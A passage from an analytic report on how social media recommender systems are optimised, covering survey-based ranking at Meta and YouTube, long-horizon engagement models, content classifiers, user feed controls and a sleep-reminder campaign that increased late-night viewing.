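5. Test it on users. In a trial with more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.
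6. Watch for new side effects. Meta also tracked violations of its content standards, which fell by 0.34%.

The better ratings are partly expected, since Meta trained the model on those ratings. The rise in engagement is more surprising. The model is still a rough guide to people's interests. According to viewers' own answers, about 37% of the videos it classes as a match do not match their interests. Meta's previous method was wrong about more than half.

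"The objective" can mean several things in such a case. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What staff try to increase | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Each ranking |
| Launch test | Clicks, views or quality, against a comparison group | 1–2 weeks |
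| Holdback test | Similar measures, against users who got none of a team's new features | 6–12 months |
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue, quality | Continuous |

Meta changed the first level and judged the result partly by retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. A company can therefore add survey answers to its formula without changing its goal.

### YouTube moves from clicks to satisfaction

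In 2008 YouTube recommended whatever was most popular, and most viewing came from searches and shared links. It then personalised its recommendations and treated a click as a sign that the viewer would like the video. By 2011 its engineers had noticed that this also counted clicks on videos that disappointed the viewer as successes. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon footage, finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and has to try several more videos before one shows it.

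YouTube added watch time to its ranking formula in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The change would have failed a launch test judged on views, so managers also had to change how they defined a good result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube later reported that retention had risen in the long run.

Watch time also includes viewing that people don't value. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube's next measure was "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. As with Reels, a model predicts ratings for people who don't give them. YouTube keeps some of the actual ratings out of the training data to check the predictions.

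Suppose one video would hold a viewer for 20 minutes with a 30% chance of a high rating, and another for 10 minutes with an 80% chance. An algorithm that maximises watch time would rank the first video higher, but it would switch to the second if the platform changed the objective to valued watch time, which multiplies the minutes by the chance of a high rating and gives 6 for the first video and 8 for the second.

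Arab News reported that YouTube wanted to keep people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired viewing, and that it had dismissed concerns about trapping them among like-minded opinions. Satisfaction surveys can't settle those concerns because, as Goodrow pointed out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore lets judgements about quality override satisfaction, and Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction comes second, after "responsibility".

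YouTube also kept its older measures when it added satisfaction. *How YouTube recommends videos* still lists click-through rate and average viewing time alongside likes and surveys. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. Goodrow published neither the weights given to these measures nor any test result for adding surveys, so his account doesn't settle the dispute.

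### Facebook asks about clickbait

When Facebook surveyed people about headlines, 80% of the time they preferred ones that helped them decide whether to read the full article (*News Feed FYI*, 2014). Headlines that withheld the information needed to decide still drew a lot of clicks, so the feed promoted them.

Although the survey identified the problem, Facebook addressed it with a behavioural measure, reducing the reach of links that people clicked and then quickly left to return to the feed. This behaviour is easy to record for every link, and publishers cannot fake it directly. But the measure catches only headlines whose articles disappoint immediately, so a page that makes readers scroll for the answer would do better. Two years later, Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) said that the change had helped but that publishers were still relying on clickbait headlines,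 and announced another update.

Fortune (2016) asked whether Facebook should rely on what people do or on what they say they want, either of which can mislead.

### Why a longer session can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, argues that a platform run only to benefit its users could still misread what they want, so removing the profit motive would not be enough. It compares such a platform to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest eats nearly all of them, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

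In their model, each user has impulsive and considered preferences, and the considered ones are the ones that count. The considered side decides whether to open the app. After each item, the impulsive side may carry the user straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to leave. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the value of an item to the considered side, for as long as that side is still interested
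- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still wants more
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness"

A session has two parts. The user first views items that the considered side wants, gaining v − W from each. The user then may go on viewing out of impulse, losing W each time. On average:

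items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let W be 1 and v be 1.5, and start with a feed that holds the considered side's interest for five items and has no moreishness:

| Feed | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds considered interest for longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
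| More moreish still (q = 0.8, p = 0.67) | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from five items to six, so a launch test that counts items would score them the same, even though one makes the user better off and the other worse off. In the last row, a visit would last eight items and leave the user worse off than staying away, so the user gives up the app. The platform's managers would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement gives the user no benefit.

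Moreish items are often more enjoyable as well as harder to put down. When they are, engagement and benefit to the user can rise together for a while before they diverge. They can also diverge even when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, someone who wants to learn how to pair earphones is best served by one good video, but will watch several if they are poor.

In the model, the user's considered side decides whether to visit, which is a reason to measure return visits rather than session length. But a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, so the user visits both the feed worth 0.5 to them and the one worth 3.0. In practice, a better feed should get more visits, because people sometimes have better things to do. That advantage disappears if people open the app out of habit, which the model assumes they don't.

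### Choosing the weights

A company that has found a better measure still has to decide how much weight to give it. Staff usually decide this using launch tests, surveys and their own judgement. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) worked out the best weights in a simple model with one user and two creators.

They call a behaviour value-faithful if people do it more for items they value on reflection. A like is more value-faithful than a click, because people click on all sorts of things. But a platform ranks by predictions, and rare behaviours are hard to predict. The best weight for the user therefore depends on both properties:

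weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Suppose a survey answer has a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a like has 0.3, but the variances of their predictions are 0.6 and 0.1. The like should then get three times the weight of the survey answer, although it is half as faithful. As more people answer the survey and the predictions improve, the survey answer's weight should rise.

In this model, how easily creators can manipulate a behaviour makes no difference to the user, so it is no reason to give that behaviour less weight for the user's sake. Both creators put the same effort into manipulation and the effects cancel out, so only the creators lose. This result depends on manipulation leaving the value of the items unchanged. It is a poor guide to cases like the Polish party that told Facebook it had switched to mostly negative posts, because the switch changed what the party's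 followers read.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They had no direct measure of value, so they assumed that a "love" reaction meant someone valued a link, and rated the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". They then ranked the popular links from each month of 2017, using weights calculated from the previous month's data. By this measure, their weights produced more value than Facebook's actual weights for these reactions or weights based on value-faithfulness alone. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sites, though the formula wasn't designed to achieve either.

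Nobody saw these rankings, so the exercise can't show how readers or publishers would have responded. It does suggest that a company can improve a formula considerably without collecting any new kind of data.

Choosing weights for retention is harder. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms, and found no agreed method. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past records are more plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to the ranking. Participants did agree that more active engagement, such as a bookmark or a long comment rather than a short one, tends to matter more for retention. Facebook's 2018 formula, which weighted long comments heavily, fits that view, although long comments often start quarrels and bookmarks seldom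 do.

### What non-engagement signals do to retention

According to the same workshop, ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Platforms that kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years found that those users spent much less time there and returned less often. Another finding was that other signals can raise retention further, sometimes after an initial loss.

YouTube demoted tabloid-style and other trashy videos in its ranking. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but by the third month they were watching more than the comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing its penalties for clickbait and for pages crammed with ads had the largest effect. After a month the group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years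 it was less active. In both cases, a two-week launch test would probably have led the company to choose the wrong version.

In 2024, five of the seven platforms already used surveys about single items in ranking. Predictions of users' answers are weak, and one platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The predictions can still be useful. When Facebook added predicted answers to "was this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

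The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers, so a company can choose wording that gets the result it wants. Asking users whether a post makes them angry gets different results from asking whether it would make people angry. Former employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion.

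They knew of no clear public evidence in 2024 that item surveys improve retention. Meta's researchers have since supplied some, by choosing the question for that purpose. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions put to viewers of recommended videos, and checked how much each answer improved a forecast of whether the viewer would return the next day:

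| Question | Accuracy of the forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

They trained a model to predict the last answer and used it to promote and demote videos in a 14-day trial. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

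Bakhshi and colleagues present this as a way to align the platform's growth with users' interests, and the fall in complaints is good news. But they preferred a question about coming back to one about whether the video was worth watching, because the second did not predict retention, even though it is closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by considered preferences. A company that selects its surveys this way will get a more accurate forecast of engagement, and only incidentally a measure of benefit. Next-day return is also a narrow test. The interest question hardly improved the forecast in this comparison, yet Meta reported better retention from using it on Reels.

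Broad outcomes such as well-being are even harder to change. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and those who had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. A company that names well-being as its goal may therefore be unable to tell whether it is making progress, and will guide its decisions by a measure that is easier to change.

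### Long horizons in production

A company can also keep engagement as its measure but count more of the engagement that comes later. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube did this with reinforcement learning in one of the models that propose candidate videos for its home page and the panel beside each video. A video gets a reward only if someone clicks it, and the reward counts that activity plus a discounted share of the rewards from the next 4–10 hours. A separate model then ranks the candidates.

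YouTube could not let the system experiment freely on viewers, so it learned mainly from records of what older recommenders had shown. Those records over-represent the older systems' favourites. The engineers corrected for this by weighting each record:

weight = chance that the new policy picks the video ÷ chance that the old ones did

If the new policy would show a video 10% of the time and the old ones showed it 5% of the time, each record of it counts double. A further correction allowed for the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. Live tests gave these results:

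| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Some random variety in the training data | +0.07% | Not given |
| Correction for older recommenders | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correction for showing many videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains can't be added up, because each improvement became the baseline for the next. The gains also don't measure the value of a long horizon. Both versions in every test had the same reward, so the tests compared ways of learning rather than a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one. Chen, Beutel and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed to mean that users were "getting more enjoyment", but they reported no survey of enjoyment. They also said that users' preferences shift all the time, but didn't report testing whether the recommender was shifting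 them.

The method made elaborate tampering hard to learn because its correction adjusted for the choice of one video but ignored how the new policy would change later choices. In the earlier example, three hostile posts in a row make a user more partisan. If the older recommenders rarely showed three in a row, the records would contain little evidence that doing so increases engagement. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the weights over several steps, which should make it easier to find sequences that increase engagement, whether or not they are good for the user.

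Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has set a much longer horizon. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to increase the "lifelong" value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The system earns rewards for clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts, and adjusts a creator's ranking score for each viewer. They report that it raised both user satisfaction and the platform's profits in live tests. The incentive to change users is explicit, since the stated aim is to move people from clicking to following to giving, and to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" of viewer and creator. The reward does not distinguish between a fan who is glad to support a musician and a lonely viewer who spends too much.

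Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, gets a similar effect without reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behaviour that precedes lasting use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week and identified the 4% who then became active on at least three. Saving Pins and exploring a few subjects in depth predicted this change, but skimming many subjects did not after the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen.

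They turned these findings into three rewards. One counts saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, with less credit for later ones. Another penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The third favours Pins that someone engages with outside their established interests. Trials on the home feed gave each version 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks or so:

| Reward | Sessions with a meaningful action | Total time spent |
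|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

At first, the penalty applied to any Pin closed within a second without further action. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were coming back less often. These users decide faster, so a one-second glance was a poor sign of disappointment for them. The engineers cut the threshold to half a second, and the decline did not recur. They found the side effect because they kept measuring after the first good result and looked at groups of users separately.

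Pinterest also came closest to checking for changed preferences. With the third reward, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Wang and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted people to find new uses for the site. But the feed was showing people more unfamiliar Pins at the time, so the rise could mean either that their tastes had changed or that they had come across more things they already liked.

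A company can also lengthen the horizon by running its tests for longer, as Facebook did when the early gain from extra notifications turned into a loss. With a year-long test, the company can favour restraint without changing the model, but it is still selecting for use of the app. It may learn from a fall in use that people are annoyed, but it can't tell from a rise what they have come to want.

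### Does "long-term value" repair the proxy?

Optimising for engagement over a longer horizon partly corrects the objective. Clickbait, tabloid videos and excess notifications all raise engagement now but reduce it later, and a longer horizon counts that later loss. There is fairly good evidence for this from YouTube and Facebook, which suggests that platforms don't always have to choose between decent content and growth.

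Optimising over a longer horizon does not discourage harm unless the harm drives people away. Pinterest's engineers reason that deeper actions lead to longer sessions and that longer sessions lead people to return sooner, though they acknowledge that the second link is only a correlation. Even if it were causal, the reward would be the same whether people returned sooner because they were better served or because they had formed a stronger habit.

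The incentive to shape users also grows with the horizon, because there is more time to win back any clicks lost along the way. If slightly changing most users' tastes loses clicks at first, a recommender that counts a few hours of use has little incentive to do it, but one that counts a year may have a strong one. Small, slow effects are also the hardest to learn, so the stronger incentive does not necessarily lead to more tampering. But a company makes these effects easier to learn when it improves its methods for assigning credit over long periods.

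Predicting later engagement with an ordinary model, as Pinterest does, has the same problem as the proposal to reward predicted clicks. The predictions can include what people did because a Pin had changed their interests.

Companies could learn more by adding the comparison Freitas-Groff proposed to the experiments they already run. At the end of a trial, they would give both groups the same ranking, and a lasting difference in what people chose would suggest that the new version had changed their tastes or habits. None of the production papers described here reports such a comparison. If a company measured only return visits, a ranking that raised them by narrowing people's interests would look like an improvement. Pinterest might at least notice the narrowing, because it tracked the breadth of people's interests.

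## How changed inputs redirect a recommender

Engineers can also change the data that go into a recommender without changing its ranking formula or weights. The recommender scores each post using recorded data about the post and the user, so adding a label to the post or deleting part of the user's history can reorder the feed.

The effect of new data still depends on the objective. Suppose X's engineers could label every hoax and gave those labels to the model that predicts reactions. The model would get better at predicting who replies to hoaxes, and the formula would show those people more hoaxes. The labels would reduce the spread of hoaxes only if the company also penalised the labelled posts.

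### Labels from content classifiers

In 2019 YouTube applied such a penalty to "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and to harmful misinformation such as fake miracle cures. In his 2021 article, Cristos Goodrow explained that human raters judge a sample of videos against published guidelines, asking for example whether a video is misleading or could cause harm. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, learns to predict the raters' judgements and then flags videos across the site. YouTube recommends the flagged videos less but doesn't delete them, so people can still find them through searches and subscriptions.

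Once the penalty exists, YouTube can redirect its recommender without changing the formula again. If a new health hoax appears, raters can judge some examples and engineers can retrain the classifier.

YouTube first reported that recommended viewing of borderline videos had halved, and later put the fall at 70% for people who did not subscribe to the channels. It presumably identified the videos with its own classifier, so the figures leave out any that the classifier missed. If the classifier caught videos that made up 60% of borderline viewing, a 70% cut in those would reduce the total by only 42%, assuming viewing of the rest did not change.

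Classifiers also penalise ordinary videos, especially when the videos they target are rare. YouTube said in 2019 that less than 1% of its videos were borderline. If 100 of 10,000 videos are borderline, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 borderline videos and 198 ordinary ones. These errors are a good reason to demote flagged videos instead of removing them.

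### Removing a misleading signal

A comment usually signals approval on a recipe but often signals anger on a political post, so a company can count comments for most topics and ignore them for a few. Facebook did something similar in 2020, when it cut the weight it gave to reactions further down a chain of reshares in ranking civic and health posts.

A made-up example shows a complication:

| Post | Points from likes | Points from comments | Score with comments | Score if political comments don't count |
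|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 4 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Calm political post | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Recipe | 8 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

Ignoring comments on political posts puts the calm post above the angry one, as intended. But it also drops the calm post below the recipe, because every political post loses a source of points. Removing a signal demotes the whole topic, including its best posts, unless engineers raise the remaining political scores to compensate.

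The remaining signals may also carry some of the same information. People who are angry at a post tend to linger on it, so a ranker that still counts lingering may keep promoting some of the posts the change was meant to demote. X is trying a broader change that isn't limited to a few topics. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported in October 2026 that the For You feed would no longer rely mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

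### Buttons for unwanted posts

Users can add a negative signal themselves by marking a post "not interested". In 2022 Mozilla measured how well such buttons work on YouTube, with volunteers who had installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, or no signal for a comparison group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos:

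| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The most effective button works much like a hand-written rule, since it lets the user name a channel to avoid. More than half of the unwanted recommendations still appeared, because other channels make similar videos. Deleting a video from the history worked better than disliking it, which suggests that the record of watching a video affects recommendations more than a later dislike. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers.

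The equivalent button on TikTok had a larger effect in Kaplan and colleagues' audit, but the effect wore off when their cloned accounts started watching the topic again. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025. Tubefilter quoted the company as saying that the recommendations people get after saving reels had increased watch time. An increase in watch time doesn't show whether people who reject a kind of video see less of it.

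### Asking for a topic in plain language

Before Threads, Meta's text-based network, had any such control, its users were already writing posts that began "Dear algorithm" as a joke, according to Small (2026), in *Threads Turns ‘Dear Algo’ Meme Into Official Feature*. Several platforms have since let people type or pick what they want:

| Control | What the user does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
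| "Your Algorithm" on Instagram | Reads an AI-written list of their interests and edits it | Reels from December 2025, and all of Instagram from June 2026 |
| "Dear Algo" on Threads | Writes a public post asking for more or less of something | The main feed, for three days |
| Custom Timelines on X | Pins any of more than 75 topics | Separate feeds |
| Custom feed on YouTube | Describes a feed in a sentence | A separate feed |

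The details come from Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), IBTimes UK's *X 'Custom Timelines' Explained* (2026) and a YouTube help page. Facebook also introduced written prompts for its feed and Reels in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Elon Musk said in 2025 that by December of that year people would be able to adjust their X feeds by asking Grok, X's chatbot, according to Social Media Today. But in June 2026 Nikita Bier was still showing a prototype, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

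Neither Meta nor YouTube published a test of these controls when introducing them, so outsiders can't tell whether people who ask for less of something see less of it, or for how long. YouTube says it is monitoring the custom feed's impact on "views, watch time, and revenue". Social Media Today reported that YouTube has since expanded the feature to as many as eight feeds per person.

The closest thing to outside evidence is about Discover, Google's feed of articles. In *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026), 1492.vision, a company that sells Discover analytics to publishers, reported that Google converts each written request into instructions to show more or less of something. After six months of tracking, it found that most of the articles shown in response had not circulated much in Discover before. The requests therefore seem to change what appears. However, 1492.vision has a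 commercial interest in the subject, and the finding doesn't show that readers were happier.

The design of a control limits what people can use it for. A person trying to stop gambling could ask Threads for fewer posts about betting, but would have to make the request publicly and repeat it every three days. Controls that create a separate feed leave the main feed unchanged, at least at first. YouTube, for example, adds whatever people watch in a custom feed to their ordinary history, which may then affect their home page.

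Companies also collect statements that users didn't intend as requests for content. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December that year it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise posts, reels and advertisements. Someone who asks the chatbot how to train for a marathon may then see running videos they didn't ask for.

Auditors could test all these controls with Kaplan and colleagues' cloned accounts. One clone would ask for less of a topic, and both would keep watching that topic whenever it appeared.

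### A sleep campaign that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds, kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform randomly chose 10% of its users for the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May. Whenever one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the scores of the sleep reminders:

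score = usual score + b

The bonus b made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The bonus stopped for each user after they had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the campaign group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group, who received one through ordinary ranking.

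Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the campaign group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Those averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. For people who received one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% relative to the average for all users. People awake at 1 a.m. presumably use the app more at night than most, so the rise relative to their own usual use was probably smaller.

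The increase outlasted the campaign. These figures come from a weekly version of the analysis, so they differ slightly from the ones above:

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The late-night increase is statistically solid throughout. The later increases in total use are much less certain, since most are only about twice their standard error.

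Luo and colleagues think the campaign taught the recommender about demand it had missed. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it shows them few celebrity videos, and so collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. They also assume that the platform changes a user's feed only when the evidence is strong enough to justify the cost. In their model, the recommender updates if

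ω × |θ − m| > Δ

where θ is the share of such videos that would suit the user best, m is the recommender's current estimate, ω is the weight it gives to new evidence, and Δ is the smallest change worth making. Suppose the user would like 10% celebrity videos, the recommender's estimate is 2%, and Δ is two percentage points. Ordinary viewing, with ω at 0.1, would move the estimate by 0.8 points, so nothing changes. If the campaign raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by four points and the feed would change, even after the bonus had ended.

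Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The campaign group's feeds changed for at least eight weeks, and the kinds of video that gained most tended to be ones that celebrity fans already received. People also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered on almost all topics. If the celebrities had instead acted as advertisements, making people want more of this content, the increase should have been mainly in celebrity-related videos. A general liking for the app is also a weak explanation, because people did not spend more time on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect.

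Other evidence fits less well. The share of the feed given to games rose 3.9% over the following eight weeks, while the share given to celebrity videos rose only 0.6%. The effect on celebrity recommendations looked largest for people who had previously received a moderate amount of such content, as Luo and colleagues predicted, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

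The intervention was also very small. Luo and colleagues compare the one boosted clip with the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day, but over the whole campaign it was one video in about 3,200. The average user in the comparison group already received about eight celebrity videos a day, so it is hard to see how one more could reveal an interest that the others had not. The clip might have started a chain, in which a good response led the recommender to show a few similar videos, which then drew more good responses.

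A simpler possibility is that some people enjoyed the clip, stayed up, and got into the habit. Luo and colleagues reply that habit alone would not reshape the feed across 38 topics. But the recommender uses the time of day as an input, and people may watch different things at 2 a.m. than at lunch. If they moved some of their viewing into the night, the feed might show more games and anime and less farming and cars, as it did, without the recommender learning anything new about anyone's tastes. Checking whether the feed also changed during the day would help test this explanation.

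The platform could settle this by repeating the campaign and, for a random half of users, deleting responses to the reminders from the training data and viewing histories. If late-night use stayed high in both halves, the users themselves would have changed. If it stayed high only in the half whose responses were kept, Luo and colleagues would be right.

Either way, the campaign failed at its stated purpose. The only hint of a benefit is that people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign used it very slightly less at night during the campaign, which could easily be chance. Even on Luo and colleagues' account, the result is not user tampering, because the recommender would have found a taste that people already had, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it chose the reminders to change people's tastes.

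### Users who train their own feed

Some people skip videos they would enjoy because they don't want to be recommended more like them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated how far ahead a person has to look for this to be worthwhile. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's reflective side decides whether to start a video, and their impulsive side decides how long to keep watching.

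Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to the user and a rewarding one is worth 10, but the tempting one holds people for twice as long. Most other users prefer the tempting kind, so the recommender starts with it. If the user always watches, they get 8 every time. If they refuse once, they get nothing that time, but the recommender works out what they want and they get 10 from then on. With future value discounted by γ at each step, refusing pays if γ × 10 > 8, so γ has to be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user takes into account:

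horizon > 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If the tempting video were worth 9.5, the horizon would have to exceed 20. People who don't look that far ahead keep watching, and the recommender keeps serving the tempting videos.

Adding a button that takes 1 unit of effort to press lowers the required horizon from 5 to 3.5. The user can press it and still watch the tempting video half the time, which gives them 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 on the first step instead of nothing. A button that took less effort would lower the horizon further, and one that took 4 or more units would not help. On this reasoning, TikTok makes its feed harder to steer by hiding "Not Interested" behind a menu.

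Shirali assumes that the recommender already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, that it interprets the signal correctly, and that what the user wants stays fixed for the session. The relapses in Kaplan and colleagues' audit suggest that the signal may not affect a real feed for long. Users can also protect themselves by clicking less. In the model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a person who stops clicking ends the recommender's direct influence on their opinions, but friends who keep clicking still pass on some of its influence.

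Some users also try to influence what the algorithm shows other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content for this reason. Some campaigners, believing that the algorithm suppresses certain groups' work, ask people to like those groups' posts.

Fedorova and colleagues modelled a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. If a small group has unusual tastes, the recommender may miss their pattern and offer them whatever is popular. A collective of mainstream users can fix this by rating one of the group's favourite items more highly than they otherwise would. They have to raise the rating enough for the recommender to pick up the pattern, but not so much that it treats them as members of the small group and worsens their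 own recommendations.

The researchers tried this on records from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on records in which 80% of the fans of popular books had added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved, with little loss of overall accuracy. But a real campaign would rarely persuade 80% of mainstream users to join.

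These campaigns are meant as protests, but in the model a successful one also benefits a platform that wants engagement. This is partly because Fedorova and colleagues define engagement as the total of everyone's ratings, which the collective deliberately inflates. The platform would gain less if people with limited time gave niche posts the likes they would otherwise have given to popular ones. It could still gain from the better recommendations, because the small group would find more to engage with. A platform that measures only engagement would therefore have little reason to discourage such campaigns, and might not notice that they were protests.

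### Inputs compared with hand-written rules

Changed inputs and hand-written rules have roughly opposite strengths:

| | Changed input | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Extends to similar cases that nobody listed | Covers only what its author described |
| Predictability | Hard to foresee for any one post | Exact for any one post |
| Speed | Waits for examples, and often for retraining | Can start within minutes |
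| Evasion | Takes trial and error to fool | Often easy to avoid once known |
| Accountability | Hard to explain or appeal against | Anyone can read it, if the company publishes it |

Extending an input's coverage depends on having good examples. Where a classifier is weak, as Facebook's was for civic posts in many countries, a rule that slows fast-moving reshares can help compensate. The rule works in any language because it doesn't depend on what a post is about.

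Only the direct effect of a hand-written rule is predictable. The sleep campaign's bonus was such a rule, and the platform's staff knew exactly which scores it would change and at what hours. They could not tell from the rule that people would use the app more at night for the next two months. If Luo and colleagues are right, night-time use rose because the responses to the rule became training data.

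People can evade both. A seller can misspell a banned word, while a hoaxer may have to try many versions of a video before one gets past a classifier. Inputs from users have another weakness, because the methods Fedorova and colleagues describe would also work for a group promoting a scam. Platforms can protect these inputs with rules, such as X's requirement that negative reactions come from the home feed.

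Accountability may be the biggest difference for creators. A creator who breaks a published rule can argue about what it means, but one whose videos are demoted by a classifier may notice only that fewer people are watching, which is hard to tell apart from a loss of interest. YouTube's published rating guidelines help a little because they show what the raters look for.

Platforms still need rules wherever an occasional failure is unacceptable. Lowering the score of illegal material is not enough, because a post with high enough predicted engagement could still reach the top of someone's feed. Rules are also the quickest response to an emergency, when nobody has yet labelled any examples.

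Blocking rules are also needed when users firmly refuse a topic. Meta's *User Control* lists topic preferences alongside options to mute or snooze an account. Muting hides the account's posts, while a topic preference only changes how likely posts on that topic are to appear. Someone who has given up gambling needs to be able to mute the whole topic until they choose to unmute it. To offer this, a platform would need both a classifier that recognises betting videos and a rule that blocks them however often the person has watched them before.

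## Randomised experiments that switch or replace the ranking

Researchers have used random assignment, as in the sleep-reminder campaign, to test whether ranking changes people's politics. In some experiments they moved people between an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one. In others they used a browser extension to reorder the platform's feed, which let them try objectives that no platform offered.

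Most of these experiments measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40 points, which was about average for Americans in a large recent experiment.

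### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

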